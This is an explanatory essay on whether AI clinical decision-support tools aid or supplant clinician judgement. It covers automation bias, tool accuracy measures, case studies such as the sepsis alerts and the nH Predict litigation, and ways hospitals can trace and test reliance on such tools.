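# Whether AI health tools can support clinical judgement without replacing it

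## Clinical judgement and the tools that touch it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as the warning a doctor sees when prescribing penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy. Newer tools, many of them built with machine learning, suggest diagnoses, mark suspicious areas on scans, rank patients by risk and draft treatment plans. Their makers usually sell them as aids to a clinician who makes the final decision. Whether the clinician really makes it depends on how they work in practice. A doctor who approves forty recommendations an hour without opening the charts isn't using their authority to decide.

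*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year and kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people there. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of that serious harm, so software that prompted clinicians to consider them at the right moment could in principle prevent much of it. Sánchez cautions that this assumes a tool's accuracy passes to the clinician who uses it. Some people want a clinician to make the final decision in every case because software leaves things out. Others argue that for certain narrow tasks this extra step adds delay or error, and that patients would do better without it.

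### What a clinician does in reaching a decision

Clinicians use clinical judgement when they weigh findings, uncertainty, risks and a patient's wishes to reach a decision about that patient. In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor gathers findings by listening to the patient's chest, measuring her oxygen level and asking when the breathlessness began, and learns that she had a knee replacement three weeks ago at another hospital. The doctor forms hypotheses, including a flare-up of COPD, pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung).

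Then she weighs the risks. A flare-up may be the most likely explanation, but a missed clot can kill, and surgery makes clots more likely. The scan that would show whether there is a clot involves radiation and an injection of dye, and the drugs that treat a clot can cause bleeding. Finally, she adapts the decision to the patient, who once had a bleeding ulcer, looks after her husband at home and badly wants to avoid a night in hospital.

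Textbook accounts describe much of clinical judgement as a fixed sequence of steps. *Theory and Practice of Integrating Machine Learning and Conventional Statistics*, a review of medical data analysis, lists four: gathering data, generating hypotheses, interpreting the data and evaluating the hypotheses. It adds that experienced clinicians may not go through them deliberately. Sánchez describes the standard psychological model, in which experts move between fast pattern recognition and slow analysis. Working memory holds only about four items, which limits how many rival diagnoses anyone can compare under pressure.

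Researchers disagree about what causes diagnostic errors. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, attribute most to faulty judgement and relatively few to missing knowledge. They emphasise anchoring (keeping a first impression despite later evidence) and premature closure (settling on an answer before considering the necessary evidence). Sánchez reads the literature as showing that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much as biases do. The cause matters when choosing a tool. A list of diagnoses that includes clots helps a doctor who has forgotten that a clot can look like a COPD flare-up, but a tool that suggests a plausible answer may lead a doctor inclined to accept the first one to stop looking sooner.

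### The main kinds of tool

Alerts and risk scores turn patient data into a warning or a number. A sepsis alert, for example, monitors vital signs and blood results and notifies a nurse when the pattern suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Image readers detect or classify findings in a scan, a photograph or a heart tracing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, an article on European data protection law, gives the example of software that classifies a photographed skin lesion as benign or malignant. The clinician can check the label fairly easily by looking at the lesion. Image readers are also used in specialties where doctors already make fewer errors than in many other areas of medicine. Sokol and colleagues put the error rate in visual specialties such as radiology and dermatology at 1 to 2%, compared with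 around 15% in many other areas.

Whether software counts as an image reader or an alert depends on its output, regardless of its input. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, a comparison of the two countries' device listings, groups a product with alerts and risk scores if its main output is a triage notification. Software that moves a suspicious head scan to the front of the radiologist's queue would belong in that group.

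Assistants built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, have a wider scope. Suppose the emergency department in the invented case has one. It reads the breathless patient's record and lists a COPD flare-up, pneumonia and heart failure as likely diagnoses, with a chest X-ray and blood tests as the next tests to tell them apart. It leaves out pulmonary embolism. This invented error is plausible because the knee replacement appears only in a scanned letter from the other hospital, which the software did not process.

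Record summarisers condense a long chart or a conversation into a summary a clinician can read quickly. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes the fastest-spreading related tool, the ambient scribe, which listens during a visit and writes the medical note. The scribe doesn't propose a diagnosis, but the next doctor may rely on its note.

An autonomous tool's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. The best-established example examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez reviews a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which the system met its targets without a specialist checking the images at the point of care.

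The same product can also change from a supervised tool into an autonomous one. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in Utah, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. This is called having a clinician in the loop, meaning that a clinician must review or approve the output before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews the sent prescriptions each week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. The software may be the same for patient 101 as for patient 100, but a physician no longer reviews the prescription in time to stop a bad one.

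Nolla's chief executive argues that the drugs carry little risk. That is fair for acne cream, but harder to apply to Utah's earlier scheme, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have written. Renewal can require clinical judgement. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients asking for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

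### Four stages at which automation can act

The kind of tool is therefore a poor guide to how much of the decision it takes over. A better one comes from engineering. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them a little, a lot or not at all:

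- Acquiring information. Software that sharpens a blurred MRI scan acts here.
- Analysing information. Software that measures an interval on a heart tracing adds a new fact without naming a disease.
- Selecting a decision. Software that reports "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm, has chosen among the possible answers.
- Carrying the decision out. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous rhythm and delivers the shock itself.

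Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. A tool that does little at one stage may have a large effect at another. The invented assistant has most of its influence at the stage of selecting a decision, because its list sets the range of diseases the doctor is likely to consider. It carries nothing out, so a hospital committee that looked only at the last step, where she must order every test herself, would conclude that she is in charge. But if the assistant lists three diagnoses and the right one is a fourth, her control over the final order does little to help the patient, even if she chooses carefully among the three.

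A record summariser can strongly influence clinical judgement even earlier in the process. If it omits a knee operation from its summary of a 200-page chart, and nobody has time to reread the chart, every later step relies on an incomplete history. An infusion pump, by contrast, controls the delivery of a drug minute by minute but leaves the choice of dose to a clinician.

Labels that cover a whole product tend to hide this. The American Medical Association has sorted AI services into three categories for its billing codes, as Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. "Assistive" software detects relevant data, such as a spot on a mammogram. "Augmentative" software analyses or measures data, for example to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. "Autonomous" software interprets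 data and reaches clinical conclusions independently.

The last category, "autonomous", has three levels. At the lowest, the software offers diagnoses or treatment options, and a clinician must act to put them into effect. At the middle level, it starts the action but gives an alert and a chance to reject or change its output. At the highest, a clinician who objects must intervene without being prompted. The invented assistant seems to fit the lowest level, even though most hospitals would call it decision support and nothing it lists takes effect until the doctor acts. The billing category for the mark on the mammogram is "assistive", which understates its role, because singling out one spot as suspicious already gives a provisional answer to the radiologist's question.

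Sokol and colleagues go further and call "decision support" a misnomer for most current tools, because these give ready-made conclusions that compete with the clinician's own. That criticism is too broad for software that sharpens a scan or measures an interval, but it describes the hypothetical assistant well. Regulators' own definitions of decision support determine a product's legal status but not how it affects a tired doctor.

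### How often a tool is right

Evaluations of these tools use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Clinicians notice this measure most in daily work because it determines how often an alarm is worth answering.

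Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. The retinal system in Sánchez's review had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The table applies those figures to 10,000 people in each of two imaginary clinics, generously assuming that the software performs equally well in both.

| | Clinic where 20% have the disease | Clinic where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
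| Have the disease, flagged | 1,744 | 174 |
| Have the disease, missed | 256 | 26 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 744 | 911 |
| Do not have it, not flagged | 7,256 | 8,889 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 16% |

In the second clinic, five out of six flags are false, so staff learn from experience to discount them. Staff who ignored every flag would usually be right, but they would miss all 174 people whom the software had correctly identified. Staff also learn to trust the absence of a flag, because only 26 of the 8,915 people without one have the disease.

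These measures also apply to text. The invented assistant's sensitivity for pulmonary embolism is the share of patients with the condition for whom the assistant lists that diagnosis. A version that listed pulmonary embolism for every patient would have 100% sensitivity but would not help the doctor decide which patients to scan.

### Automation bias and the opposite fault

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes cockpits where computers already flew the aircraft, calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions and recommended or carried out decisions. Designers had added much of this automation to reduce human error, but the researchers suspected that it also produced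 new kinds of error.

Psychologists divide these errors into two types. A commission error is doing the wrong thing because the tool recommended it, and an omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. A single incomplete list could lead the doctor in the invented case to make both. She might treat a COPD flare-up because it tops the list, despite signs that point elsewhere, and never think of a clot because the list does not mention one.

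In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured both types of error in 80 undergraduates doing a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students who had the same instruments but no aid. On another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

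The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, well below the true figure of 94%, so blind faith does not explain these results. Students who had the aid still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses across all 100 events, against 84 for those without it. Judging the aid's effect requires looking at both this gain and the new errors.

Professionals were also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in flight scenarios with similar traps. Making the pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this came from a post hoc analysis, and careful people may simply feel more accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared,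 which is a reason to be wary when a clinician reports having checked.

Medicine has everyday examples of both errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, sketches an omission error in which a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, calls this "AI omission trust" and extends the term to low risk scores that staff read as active reassurance.

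Lazy or gullible users do not explain all this. Alberdi (2009) objects that even the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it points managers towards more training and stricter procedures, which do not address every cause. Automation bias also differs from deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it, because a clinician with automation bias was still able to catch the error.

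People also make the reverse mistake and reject correct advice. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* uses the common term for this, algorithm aversion. Engineers recognized both mistakes early on. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished in 1997 between misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting it).

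*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a clear medical case of disuse in Copenhagen. Developers built software to analyse emergency calls and alert the dispatcher when a caller seemed to be describing a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the software was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers, with slightly lower specificity and a lower positive predictive value. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. The dispatchers seem to have largely disregarded the alerts.

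Nobody has studied why the dispatchers overrode the software. Hildt suggests poor training, distrust of software that gave no reasons, and the number of false alerts as possible reasons. Each false alert could send an ambulance away from someone who needed it, so if false alerts were the cause, the dispatchers' caution was partly sensible. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The override rate alone cannot show whether clinicians have achieved this. Someone also has to check which of the rejected recommendations were correct.

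## Finding where a tool has begun to make the decision

A tool's type is little guide to its role in a decision, so anyone assessing a tool has to follow a decision through the hospital. It helps to choose a narrow decision, such as whether to scan the breathless patient in the invented case for a clot, because a question like "Is the assistant safe?" is too broad to trace.

### Tracing one decision from arrival to action

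Finding where a tool has begun to make the decision starts with listing every step between the patient's arrival and the action, including who does it, what they are looking at and roughly how long they take. The list needs to come from watching real cases, because the hospital's policy probably states that a doctor reviews the full record, and the doctor may believe that she does, but in practice she may not.

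A reviewer can then mark each step where software produces something that a person or another program uses, and ask what would happen if the tool produced no output. Without the triage score, the nurse would rank the queue herself. But if the record summary disappeared on a busy night, perhaps nobody would read the chart, which would mean the summary has already replaced reading it.

The next step is to ask what would happen if the tool raised a false alarm and what would happen if it missed something, since staff may catch one error and not the other. For each error, the reviewer looks for the first person who has the information, time and authority to stop it before the action takes effect. That person's information has to come from somewhere other than the tool. A consultant who approves the plan after reading the tool's summary brings no new information, despite being more senior.

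Here is the trace for the breathless patient, in a hospital that uses software at every step.

| Step | What the software does | If it were silent | If it were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Scores urgency and orders the queue | The nurse ranks patients herself | A low score leaves the patient waiting, and nobody reassesses her until her turn |
| Reading the record | Summarises the chart | The doctor skims the chart or skips it | The knee replacement is missing, unless the doctor asks about operations |
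| Forming a diagnosis | Lists likely diseases | The doctor makes her own list | The clot is missing, unless she thinks of it |
| Ordering tests | Proposes tests to match the list | The doctor chooses the tests | Nobody orders the scan |
| Writing the note | Drafts the note | The doctor writes it | The next doctor inherits the error |

The most important safeguard is the doctor's question to the patient about recent operations, which takes ten seconds. The answer doesn't pass through any software, so it can reveal the gap in the summary and prompt the doctor to consider a clot. If a hospital shortened bedside interviews because its summaries were so good, it would remove the check that made those summaries acceptable to use.

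If nobody could catch an error before the action, the tool is making that decision, whatever its label. If somebody could, the hospital has to test how often they would, because the trace can't show that. The trace does show where to look, and support can turn into replacement by at least six routes.

### The tool chooses what the clinician sees

Triage scores, record summaries and AI-drafted notes determine which findings a clinician has to weigh, and what they leave out is hard to notice.

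Nguyen's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* describes a primary care programme at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. An AI agent takes the patient's history, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and sends a physician a structured summary, which allows a quick telehealth consultation. The physician still decides, but the agent has already chosen which follow-up questions to ask. A physician who doubts a reported answer, such as "no chest pain", can ask again, but nothing in the summary shows which questions the agent left out.

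Nurses meet the same problem when one shift hands over to the next. In *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports that National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed its members and found that significant portions of them disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and hand-off notes. The union campaigns against the way hospitals have introduced AI, so its survey is weak evidence of how often the notes are wrong. Still, a nurse who has spent twelve hours with a patient can compare the note with what they observed, which the arriving nurse, who has only the note, cannot do.

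Alerts also direct nurses' attention, which is scarce on a ward. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, gave bone marrow transplant patients the BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracks vital signs. According to Scientific American, it frequently produced alerts that nurses found difficult to interpret. Each alert draws a nurse towards one patient and away from others, including any she was already worried about.

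A reviewer can check whether a tool has begun to make the decision by taking ten recent decisions and asking the clinician for one fact in each that came from somewhere other than the tool. System logs can also help if they record how often staff open the documents behind a summary. Staff who almost never open them are treating the summary as the record.

### The answer arrives before the clinician has one

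Patel, a hospital doctor in Illinois, describes opening a chart and, before reading the history or examining the patient, seeing a banner that marks them as high risk for sepsis. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Patel says the starting question then changes from what might be happening with this patient to why the alert fired, and doing nothing begins to need a justification. Patel has seen colleagues start antibiotics because an alert suggested an infection that the clinical picture did not clearly support, and order tests to follow up a risk signal that did not fit what they found at the bedside.

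Each of those choices is defensible, so none would show up as an error in a case review. Patel gives no counts, and one doctor's recollections can't establish how common this is.

A colleague, Brodkin, replies in the same article that doctors also make anchoring errors without alerts, especially when tired and interrupted, and that an alert may prompt someone to reconsider a diagnosis. Both could be right, because much depends on when the alert arrives. If the doctor has already formed a view, an alert can correct a bad first impression, but an earlier alert can become the first impression. This is why experimenters have varied the order of human and AI opinions.

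The risk is probably greatest when a symptom has many possible causes. Nguyen cites an American study of about 42.6 million emergency visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related condition), and more than half had causes outside the heart. The doctor's first job with such a patient is to keep several explanations open. Nguyen imagines a trainee who skips this step and asks an AI tool for the most likely diagnoses. The reply looks complete, but it depends entirely on what the trainee chose to type.

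Timestamps often show whether clinicians open the output before or after they examine the patient. In their notes, an assessment that begins "sepsis alert noted, no clear source" is a response to the software. Reviewers can also ask clinicians what they thought before they saw the output, and note when they have no answer.

### There is no time to check

Suppose a hospital doctor receives 30 AI-drafted letters and notes in a shift, and checking each one properly against the chart takes 3 minutes. Checking them all would take 90 minutes, nearly a fifth of an eight-hour shift.

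Now suppose she has only 30 minutes. She can check ten drafts properly and sign the other twenty unread, or she can spend one minute on each draft, which is enough to catch a clumsy sentence but not a missing operation. If one draft in twenty contains a serious error, the twenty she signs unread under the first plan will contain one on average. Over 200 shifts a year, she will sign about 200 serious errors, even if she catches every error in the ten drafts she checks each shift.

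The tool may still be worth having. If she would have needed 6 minutes to write each document herself, the drafts save 180 minutes of writing and take 90 minutes to check, so she gains an hour and a half. The problem arises when managers count all 180 minutes as saved and fill them with more patients.

*When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) calls this checking "verification work" and argues that ordinary productivity measures often miss it. Inpatient and intensive care staff may face dozens of alerts a shift, and many of these require a written response whether or not they are important. Modi cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more frequent alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. A more accurate model may therefore not solve the problem if it also produces more output.

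*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the brain. About a third thought the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the software's benefits.

The most extreme example is an unproven allegation against the American insurer Cigna, whose patients are suing over a system called PxDx. Their complaint alleges that PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. If the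 alleged speed is right, a doctor's name on a denial would not show that the doctor had judged the claim.

Doctors may be approving a tool's outputs without reading them fully if the usual time between opening an output and approving it is shorter than the time it takes to read one. It is also suspicious if the number of drafts doubles but the doctors' total checking time stays the same.

### Disagreeing costs more than agreeing

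A clinician may have the time and knowledge to reject an output but still accept it, because rejecting it brings extra work or risk. Some hospitals track how often staff override their tools. Modi reports that clinicians in some organisations feel they must explain more when they ignore AI guidance than when they follow it. A doctor with a mild doubt will often accept an output if that takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form.

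Fear of being sued may have the same effect. Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment with mock jurors, which they first posted as a preprint titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* and then published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a possible stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, so they needed a brain scan to rule out a bleed. The AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

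The researchers kept the injury and the radiologist's mistake the same and varied only how the radiologist had worked. Some participants read that the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. Of these, 106 of 142 (nearly 75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others read that the radiologist interpreted the scan first without the AI and then again with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. In that group, 74 of 140 (53%) found a failure. The 22-point gap therefore comes from whether the radiologist interpreted the scan before seeing the AI's output.

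AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the double-read figure was nearly the same as in scenarios with no AI. That suggests jurors are harsher on a radiologist who rejects a correct AI flag than on one who errs without AI, and that recording an opinion before seeing the flag can remove most of the difference. The second look probably helped by making the radiologist seem more careful. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the AI, but that seems an odd fit because this radiologist had rejected the AI's flag.

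The participants answered an online survey about an invented case, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The case was also one in which the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false flag has usually harmed nobody and won't be in court. But when she makes the decision, she doesn't know whether the AI is right. If she believes she will be judged more harshly for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with the software, she has a reason to agree with it that has nothing to do with the scan.

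A larger experiment helps to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average ratings of the 1,202 Americans by the dose the patient received.

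| Dose the patient received | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, agreeing with the AI raised the doctor's rating by about 0.4 of a point. The effect is modest, but it appears even when the doctor who rejected the AI was giving standard care. The doctor who departed from both the AI and standard practice received the lowest rating. The German physicians also rated that doctor lowest, which matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

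Clinicians don't always give in to this pressure. In the survey of radiologists who used the bleed detector, only 2 of 65 agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But their answers may reflect their opinions better than their behaviour, and the tool's false alarms had annoyed many of them.

A reviewer can test whether rejecting a tool's output is harder than accepting it by doing each once and counting the clicks, minutes and signatures required. The reviewer can also ask staff what happened to the last colleague who wrongly overrode the tool and the last who wrongly followed it. If only the first had to attend a meeting about it, everyone on the ward will have learned that overriding the tool is riskier for them than following it.

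### The organisation treats the output as the rule

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol when the software flagged a patient, unless a physician approved an override. Beebe said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts the case from a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023. The account is Beebe's own and doesn't establish whether the patient had sepsis.

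The problem can extend to staffing. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse whose day is based on the experiences of real ones. She had asked not to work one shift but had to work it anyway, because all week she could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling software. Nurses have begun to bargain over such matters. By early November 2026, those at Allegheny General Hospital had won AI protections in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

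A good reply to Beebe's complaint is that protocols constrained clinicians long before AI, and patients often benefited. Brodkin points out that spotting a deteriorating patient used to depend on how vigilant a particular doctor or nurse was, so care varied. Scientific American has also reported that TREWS, a sepsis program, proved valuable when researchers tested it. In Beebe's case, the software only triggered a protocol that required the blood draw. A simple rule about temperature and heart rate might have flagged the same man. If compulsory blood tests catch enough sepsis early, some needless ones may be acceptable.

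That reply answers the objection that a mandatory response is wrong in itself, but it is a weaker defence of a rule that staff can't quickly override. If a protocol lists its criteria, a nurse can show that her patient falls outside them, but if it depends on a score whose workings she can't see, she can offer only her own judgement, which the rule already ranks below the score. Hospitals can also make an alert less binding. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes Composer, a sepsis tool whose alert prompts emergency staff to consider sepsis without committing them to treat it.

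The main dispute in the litigation over nH Predict is whether a rule existed, which nobody disputes in the case of Beebe. nH Predict is software from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. Among other things, the software estimates how long a patient will need in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

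The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage, knowing that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The few who appeal probably have stronger cases than the many who don't, so these figures don't establish the "90% error rate" claimed in social media posts. HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and says that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, it may matter more than the appeal figures, because punishing staff for departing from a forecast turns it into an instruction.

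UnitedHealth denies the central claim. According to its *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only physicians can deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. The company accepts that coordinators use the software to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue, but says the coordinators make the final choice of date.

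The tracing procedure is useful here even if the company's account is accurate. Each review ends with the coordinator either authorising more care or referring the case to a physician, who may deny it. A forecast that was too short could therefore lead someone to consider ending coverage earlier. A physician who examined the file independently could still correct the error, but it remains an open question whether physicians did so.

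No court has decided whether UnitedHealth uses its nH Predict tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the claims against the company but let two contract claims proceed, as The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, but not its source code or data. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly left for later the question of whether the company uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

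The same order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as the software was introduced, so we can't tell from the rise which change caused it.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs argue in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid, because a policy without the promised human review was worth less than its price.

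An assessor doesn't have to wait for a verdict to check whether a tool has begun to make the decision elsewhere. They can look for the tool's number in staff targets and plot what happened against what the tool predicted. A closer match than patients' varied recoveries would suggest is a reason for suspicion. They can also ask who on the night shift can reject the output without asking permission. An organisation may have good reasons to hand a task to software, but it should do so deliberately.

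### The patient never reaches a clinician

All the routes so far begin with a patient in the health system. Nguyen notes that many people now turn to AI for health advice and sometimes trust it a great deal. When they act on its answer without seeing a clinician, there is no clinical judgement for the tool to support.

The breathless woman in the invented case, who is desperate to avoid a night in hospital, could easily do this. Suppose she tells a chatbot she has COPD and is more breathless than usual, but doesn't mention her knee because she sees no connection. The chatbot gives sensible advice about COPD flare-ups, and she stays at home with a clot in her lung. A good chatbot might have asked about recent surgery or told her to go straight to hospital. If it did neither, nobody else could have noticed, and a trace that starts at the hospital would miss the episode.

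It is unfair to compare the chatbot only with a careful doctor, because some people would otherwise have had no advice or waited a month for an appointment. Here too, the right question is whether the person would have called a doctor or just worried without the chatbot. The breathless woman might have called her doctor that same morning.

Hospitals can create this route themselves. In Wells and Park's composite account, an "AI nurse" on a screen handles an older man's discharge. It can't understand his accent, he doesn't understand how to follow up with his specialists, and he throws a shoe at the screen. His confusion was obvious, but a politer patient might have nodded, gone home and missed the appointments.

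A hospital that runs the tool can count the conversations that end without a person getting involved and call a sample of those patients a week later. It has no such records for a public chatbot, and people who stay at home and get worse may never appear in its figures. Clinicians can fill in some of this missing information by asking new patients whether they consulted an AI, what they told it, and whether its answer led them to delay seeking care.

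## Testing whether clinicians follow wrong advice

Tracing a decision shows who could catch a tool's error. To learn how often they would, a hospital has to give its clinicians some wrong outputs and record what they do. It should do this with invented or past cases before clinicians start using the tool, because deliberately introducing errors into a current patient's care would be unethical.

### How a better average can hide a loss

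Suppose the emergency department in the running example tests its assistant on 1,000 patients, all of whom have a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism). Without the assistant, doctors find the clot in 80% of them. The assistant fails to list pulmonary embolism for 10% of the patients. Doctors using it find the clot in only 50% of those patients, but in 95% of the rest. These figures are invented.

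| | Patients | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool lists the clot | 900 | 720 | 855 | +135 |
| Tool omits the clot | 100 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 905 (90.5%) | +105 |

The bottom row shows a useful tool, with 105 extra diagnoses. But when the tool omits the clot, accuracy falls by 30 points, and doctors miss the clot in 30 people whom they would have diagnosed without the tool. Those people may have something in common, such as an operation at another hospital, and if so, similar patients will keep being harmed. A hospital that knows this can tell its doctors to ask about surgery, but it can't learn this from the average.

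The overall figure depends on the share of cases the tool gets wrong (*e*), the clinicians' accuracy when it is right (*R*) and their accuracy when it is wrong (*W*):

Overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × *W*

The benefit disappears when the clinicians' accuracy with the tool equals their unaided accuracy (*U*), at *e* = (*R* − *U*) ÷ (*R* − *W*). In the example, that is (95 − 80) ÷ (95 − 50), or one case in three. If the tool is wrong more often than that, the department would find more clots without it. A tool that omits 10% of clots at the hospital that developed it could come much closer to that limit at a hospital where many records are scanned letters.

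The table assumes that unaided doctors do equally well in both groups. That may be false, since cases the tool gets wrong may also be hard for doctors. If unaided doctors would have found only 60 of the 100 clots that the tool omits, its omissions cause doctors to miss 10 more clots instead of 30. So the test has to measure doctors' unaided accuracy on the same cases that the tool gets wrong. It also has to include patients without a clot, because a tool that suggests clots too often will lead to unnecessary scans.

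### What to count

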